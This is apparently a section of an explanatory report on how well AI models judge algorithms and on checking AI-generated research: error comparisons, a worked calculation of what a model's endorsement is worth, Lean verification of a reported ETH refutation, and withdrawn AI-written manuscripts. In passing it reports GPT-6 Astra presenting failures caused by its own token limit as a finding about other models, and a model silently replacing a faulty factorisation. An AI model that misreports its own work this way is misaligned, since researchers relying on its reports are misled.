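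To compare the mistakes themselves, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had medallists from international programming contests examine 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and 125 from people with a similar contest rating. That rating was in roughly the top 5% of human contestants, so these people were much more skilled than the students in the studies of misconceptions.

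The medallists found 34 more errors in algorithm logic in o3-mini's submissions than in the human ones, but 25 fewer logic errors in implementation. People more often had a sound idea and then made a mistake in the code, such as starting a variable at the wrong value, while o3-mini more often wrote clean code for an algorithm that did not work.

Part of this difference arises because people could run their programs on the example inputs printed with the problem before submitting, but o3-mini could not. The o3-mini submissions included 45 more programs that failed even on those examples. A person would probably have caught and discarded some of the same faulty algorithms, so they never appeared among the human failures. A model that can run its own code should look more like the human contestants in this respect.

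Later studies of models' failures did not compare them with humans' failures, and they only partly support the pattern. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) also reports that wrong answers were the most common failure. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an unusually large number of programs that did not compile, so not every model is good at writing code that compiles.

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 contest problems. When the models had to write a plan and a proof first, only one of their 314 failures came from exceeding the time limit. This is weak evidence of how well they judged cost, because each program ran on at most three public tests, which are usually small.

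### How alike the errors are

Current models do not seem to share the basic misunderstandings that misled some of the school students. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about what short Python programs do, with answer choices that included a typical student mistake. All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every question correctly. The smallest Qwen models got 83% right. Another model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the questions, which could have made them easier for models. No students took the test.

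The questions covered how Python works rather than how long programs take. The tests of complexity prediction showed that a model can follow a program correctly and still misjudge its complexity. It is not yet known whether the same surface features mislead students and models. One experiment, based on the pair of functions for calculating powers, would give both groups many pairs of programs in which the shorter is sometimes faster and sometimes slower, and check whether length affects their answers.

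When Chambon and colleagues varied the wording of their question, QwQ 32B seemed to interpret big-O as programmers usually do. This result does not show whether models confuse upper bounds with worst cases.

Models and students both seem to prefer efficient solutions, sometimes when they shouldn't. When Chambon and colleagues asked models for a slower program, the models often wrote the usual fast one. Krishnamurthi and colleagues describe earlier research in which students rejected certain program structures as inefficient, although those structures generally led to more correct programs. They have also seen students resist going through a list more than once, for example to add up the numbers in one pass and find the largest in another, even though two passes still take linear time.

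These preferences probably have different causes. The standard fast solution appears many times in the models' training data, while the students were reacting to code that looked wasteful. In *DePro* (2026), two competitive programmers compared how people and a model repaired contest programs. The paper reports that when the approaches were similar, the result was usually a well-known solution. This is consistent with the model reproducing familiar methods, but it does not show why people chose the same ones.

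The students' reactions could also be hard to correct. Krishnamurthi and colleagues noticed that students became more willing to go through a list twice after learning that some compilers merge the two passes into one, and stayed more willing even when told that their own compiler did not do this. This informal observation suggests that the students' objection to a second pass did not depend only on running time.

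Students and models are most clearly alike in their confidence. Students stayed confident after seeing 18 optimisations that most of them did not know, and the models in Barkan and colleagues' job experiment still overestimated how often they would succeed after seeing their earlier failures. Researchers measured these effects under very different conditions, since the students saw evidence that they lacked relevant knowledge, while the models saw evidence that they had given wrong answers. Some models also learned to be more selective, and the students' answers changed considerably over a semester.

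People and models also find different problems difficult. Li, Broner and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities of Generative AI*, tested GPT-4 on university questions about data structures and algorithms. With little or no help, it solved seven of nine questions on dynamic programming, which students find hard, but only two of five on binary trees, which students find easier. The study used few questions and an old model, but its results suggest that we shouldn't assume a model that handles a hard topic has mastered the easier ones.

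### The missing comparison with professionals

Students are not expert algorithm designers, and none of these studies measured how often professional developers or researchers misjudge a program's cost. Dargan and colleagues cite a survey of developers and others in which more than a quarter of respondents named a program's runtime behaviour, including its speed, as part of code quality. The survey shows what respondents value but doesn't measure how accurately they judge it.

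The closest thing to a comparison comes from the checks on Chambon and colleagues' labels. Human reviewers agreed with the measured time complexity more often than the best model did. However, the programs and the scoring differed, and the reviewers could presumably take their time. A fair comparison would give professionals and current models the same programs, the same amount of time and the same opportunity to run the programs.

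## What this means for research results produced by AI

A research group that uses a model to invent algorithms can also ask it which of them work. This would save a lot of checking if the model's answers were reliable enough. Their reliability depends on what share of the algorithms are correct and on how often the model labels correct and incorrect ones as working.

### What an endorsement is worth

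Suppose, for illustration, that a model proposes 100 algorithms, of which 30 are correct. It then reviews them and endorses 90% of the correct ones (27) and 72% of the incorrect ones (about 50). Only 27 of the 77 endorsed algorithms, or about 35%, are correct. The review therefore helps very little, since 30% would be correct if the algorithms were picked at random.

A stricter review might endorse 45% of the wrong algorithms and still endorse 90% of the right ones. It would then endorse 27 right algorithms and about 32 wrong ones, which raises the share of endorsed algorithms that are right to 46%. The 72% and 45% are the shares of failed software changes that got high estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study, without and with an instruction to search for bugs. The 90% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for the stricter review, since that instruction also lowered the estimates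 for changes that worked. If the stricter review endorsed only 75% of the right algorithms, the share would be 42%.

If a fraction r of the algorithms are right, and the review endorses a fraction s of the right ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then the share of endorsed algorithms that are right is rs/(rs + (1 − r)f). In the table, s is fixed at 90%.

| Right algorithms among 100 | Wrong ones endorsed | Share of endorsed algorithms that are right |
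|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72% | 35% |
| 30 | 45% | 46% |
| 10 | 72% | 12% |
| 10 | 45% | 18% |

The lower two rows are probably closer to research on open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that an OpenAI model solved under 10% of the problems it received. Khaitan and colleagues' model resolved about the same share of its chosen conjectures.

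For 90% of the endorsed algorithms to be right, the review could endorse only about 4% of the wrong ones if 30 in 100 algorithms were right. If 10 in 100 were right, it could endorse only about 1% of the wrong ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, no review by reading alone came near those rates. Rejections are more reliable than endorsements. In the first example, about 20 of the roughly 23 algorithms the model rejects are wrong.

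### How errors add up

A paper about a new algorithm usually makes several claims, for example that the algorithm is correct, runs in O(n log n) time, beats the standard program on real data and needs less memory, and that nobody has published it before. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would have to be about 98% likely.

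Errors in different claims are often linked. A mistake in the algorithm can also invalidate the claims about speed and memory, though it has little to do with whether the idea is new. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold ranges from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

Each step of a long proof must be far more reliable than each step of a short one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the final result needed only 3,000 of these, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 3,000 were right would be about 5%. Lean checked them all, so nobody has to rely on an estimate like this.

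### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science, which concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work.

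Cleverer methods take fewer steps. An entry in an online list of open problems, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps instead of 10^30. But the exponent is still a fixed fraction of n, so the number of steps still grows exponentially.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time in the worst case. To refute it, someone had to find a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) means that the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows.

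An internal Claude model found a 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model wrote 14 million tokens with no human input, although researchers later worked with Claude on the presentation. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that a model at OpenAI found such an algorithm on the same day. Both companies announced their results on October 26, with Lean proofs.

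*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n/√log n goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gave up the best bound to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches, but state that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own.

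The simpler proofs let people understand the result. They are also separate evidence for it, since a mistake in one proof may not appear in another. It no longer matters how confident either company's model was in its algorithm.

### What Lean checks

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from existing definitions and theorems, and that the proof establishes the theorem stated in the file. It cannot check whether that theorem is the one the researchers intended.

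The coin example from an earlier section shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended claim. Suppose someone writes a formal statement that the greedy rule always returns coins that add up to the right amount. This is true for coins worth 1, 3 and 4, because the rule can always finish with 1s, and Lean would accept a proof. But the statement leaves out the requirement to use as few coins as possible, so the proof would hold even though the rule pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3.

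Someone therefore has to read the formal statement. Anthropic kept the statement file for its 3-SAT result short to make this easier. Its paper reports that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The comparison is a weaker check than it may seem, because copies of one model can miss the same errors.

People outside the companies did some of this reading. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, although with a weaker bound than the paper's. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

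In OpenAI's Lean proof, the exponent contains (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. Both versions refute ETH because the fraction in each exponent goes to zero. The difference would matter to a researcher who wanted to build on the paper's exact bound, which the Lean proof doesn't establish.

### Checking the cost model

A formal statement about running time also has to define a step. If any calculation could count as one step, someone could write a valid but worthless proof that 3-SAT can be solved in one step.

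Both 3-SAT proofs in Lean count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcement. On November 6 he reported checks that close the gap for both companies' proofs. According to Novaknown, a few of the connecting steps are still written in prose, and Claude agents wrote the formal part.

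This gap was unlikely to invalidate the refutation. Moving a program between standard machine models usually slows it by a polynomial factor at most, for example from T steps to T². If T is 2^(f(n)) and f(n) is negligible compared with n, then T² is 2^(2f(n)), and 2f(n) is also negligible compared with n. The same slowdown could invalidate a claim about an everyday algorithm, because an n log n running time would become slower than n² when squared. The choice of machine therefore matters more when the claimed improvement is small.

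Proving even simple facts about running time can take a lot of work in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a well-known theorem about randomised algorithms. Its written proof consists of one formula and an argument about probabilities. Claude could formalise the probability argument without much difficulty. The hard part was proving that a machine can combine strings of bits with simple logical operations in polynomial time, a fact so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account. A reader accepts this at once on paper, but Lean requires a full description of the computation and a proof of how many steps it takes.

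Formalising the argument can also reveal small gaps. The probability argument needs n^k to be less than 2^n, which is true for all large enough n but, when k = 2, fails for n = 2, 3 and 4. A complete proof therefore has to handle short inputs separately.

Soon after Fortnow drafted the post, OpenAI published a Lean proof of a major theorem about how much randomness helps programs with very little memory. He then suggested that readers might ignore the whole post. A model can evidently do this work, but a Lean proof of correctness does not necessarily include a proof of running time, which requires a separate statement and can be much more laborious.

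### Why the new algorithm is no faster in practice

A big-O bound applies only once n is large enough, and for 3-SAT that is far beyond anything a computer could store.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the hidden constant in the new exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For a million variables, log n is about 19.9, and the new exponent is about 0.97n. The older method's exponent is 0.386n, which is much better. The new exponent falls below 0.386n only when n exceeds about 2^560, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

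The real algorithm is even further from being useful. Szeider worked out from OpenAI's paper how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than try every setting of the variables. The version that achieves the main theorem's bound needs at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, and the version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables. On every formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm that refuted ETH is therefore an exhaustive search, which is slower than existing methods.

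Programs that solve these puzzles in practice mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. They guess values until they reach a contradiction, then record a new condition that rules out the guesses responsible. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. Later researchers may find much better constants, but they would need an enormous improvement to beat it.

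The same problem arises in a smaller example. If a linear program takes 500 steps per item and an n log n program takes 10 log₂ n steps per item, the linear one is faster only when log₂ n exceeds 50, which means a list of more than a million billion items. A model that correctly identified the linear program's better complexity class and recommended it for that reason would give every user the slower program.

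### Working out the consequences

A machine-checked proof also does not show what else follows from the theorem. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown. Many of them prove that, if the assumption is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm.

These papers contain correct proofs of "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Since ETH is false, the proofs no longer give a reason to believe that the problem is hard. One such problem is to find k people in a group of n who all know one another. The obvious method checks every possible group of k people, which takes about n^k steps. ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better. Fortnow stresses that the papers' conclusions about hardness may still be true.

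The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. The best existing methods take roughly 2^n time, and translating the problem into 3-SAT produces many more than n variables. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, for example, the new algorithm would need 2^500 steps even if its exponent were only 5% of the number of variables, compared with 2^100 for the existing method.

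Someone could read the formal statement correctly, accept the proof, and still draw either of these wrong conclusions. The Lean proof is no evidence for what a model writes about the importance of its own theorem.

### When the theorem is right but the written proof is not

Models often write a paper in ordinary mathematical language and then a Lean version, and the two can contain different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean.

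The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in that range because neither factor is. The model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted it might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

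The same can happen in real research. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that some of the paper's intermediate results are stronger than their Lean versions. One result in the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of a function to control m derivatives of the solution, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

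The paper's version may still be true, and the researchers don't claim it is false. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But another mathematician who borrowed the stronger estimate from the paper would be relying on something that Lean never checked.

They also found that a model can help with the comparison. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that part of the paper, it identified the extra derivative in less than four minutes and gave the relevant page and lines of code. They could then confirm the mismatch by reading those lines. The model's answer was useful because people could check it easily, as they can with a counterexample or a witness for an endless loop.

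Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorems in the first section, this rules out a method that always works, but a careful reader can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

### Papers that failed on checking

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report by The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. By October 8, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen others.

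Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because nobody could have read them all in a day. The withdrawals also show the risk of multiplying probabilities as if claims were independent. If one sign error affected all three papers, as the report suggests, readers who treated them as three separate successes counted the same argument more than once.

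OpenAI had Lean proofs of 300 main results across the 719 remaining manuscripts. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the company warned in its notes of possible errors in results without formal proofs. Readers should therefore first check whether a particular result has a Lean proof, rather than judge the collection as a whole.

Checking the rest would take a lot of expert time. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If an expert needed a week to read each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take almost 14 years of work. If OpenAI's estimate leaves out failed attempts, the results took more computing power than it suggests, but the gap between the effort of producing them and the effort of checking them would still be large.

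Papers written by people have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of an early manuscript but then could not explain its main idea to his adviser. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and readers. Such trust can be misplaced. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired.

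Errors in experiments and code can be harder to notice, because a program that runs and prints a number seems to have worked. In an experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own token limit as a finding about other models. To discover the mistake, a reader of the final report would have had to look at the failed runs or ask how many there were.

### Results that come without a proof

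Most claims in research on algorithms have no formal proof, and many are not the kind that can be formally proved. For example, a proof assistant such as Lean cannot establish that a program is fast on a company's real data or that a benchmark represents the work people do.

A fair test of a claimed speed-up should run both programs on the same machine with the same realistic inputs. Someone should also confirm that the programs return equally good answers, because a program can become much faster by skipping a case it used to handle. The inputs should cover a wide range of sizes, since fitting a curve to running times from a narrow range often identifies the wrong complexity class.

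Benchmark scores are also less reliable if a model tries many versions of an algorithm and reports the best. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 100 tasks, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The scores will typically vary by about five points either way by chance. If the runs are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and the paper would report a nine-point improvement that is due only to luck. Testing the winning version on 100 new tasks would bring its expected score back to 50%.

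Reference answers can be wrong as well, as some of the measured running-time labels in Chambon and colleagues' benchmark probably were.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right on 60% of the questions, about 4% of its apparent mistakes are really errors in the key. If it is right on 95%, the share rises to about 36%. With a strong model, a researcher should therefore examine each disagreement before counting it as a failure. The researcher should also check some of the answers that match the key, because correcting only the disagreements can only raise the model's score.

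Claims about the literature go out of date. The list of open problems that gave the 1.307^n record also included the statement, as of August 10, 2026, that no 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT exists unless ETH fails. This correctly summarized what was known then, but less than three months later ETH had failed. A model trained on data from that summer could still repeat the statement confidently and lead its user to think such an algorithm was unlikely.

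A correct proof does not settle how researchers should treat earlier work. Howlett's August 2026 article, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported objections to OpenAI's approach to ten AI-generated results. Resolving this dispute requires examining how OpenAI obtained and presented the results, as well as whether the theorems are true.

The table below matches common claims with the evidence that would support them. The costs are rough estimates and assume a model can do much of the work.

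| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Cost of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm gives a wrong answer | A valid input on which it fails | Usually seconds to check if the right answer is available, but finding the input may take many attempts |
| The algorithm is right on every allowed input | A machine-checked proof, and a person who has read the formal statement | Hours to months for the proof, less for reading a short statement |
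| The program halts | A ranking function that a verifier accepts | Often minutes for a single loop, much longer for an intricate algorithm |
| The program can run forever | A witness that a separate program accepts | Little computing time for a short program, but models often get the witness wrong |
| The running time grows at a stated rate | A machine-checked proof with a suitable cost model, or timings over a wide range of sizes as weaker evidence | High for a proof, minutes to hours for timings |
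| The program is faster in practice | Timings of both programs on the same machine and realistic inputs, with a check of their answers | Usually hours of computing |
| The method improves a benchmark score | A run of the final version on new tasks, with a check of the reference answers | The price of new tasks and one more run |
| An experiment shows an effect | The code, the data and all the failed runs, followed by an independent repeat | Up to the cost of the original experiment |
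| The result is new, or beats the best known method | The earlier papers themselves, a current search and a specialist's opinion | Hours to days, and again whenever the field moves |
| The result has important consequences | Specialists who work through each consequence separately | Days to months |
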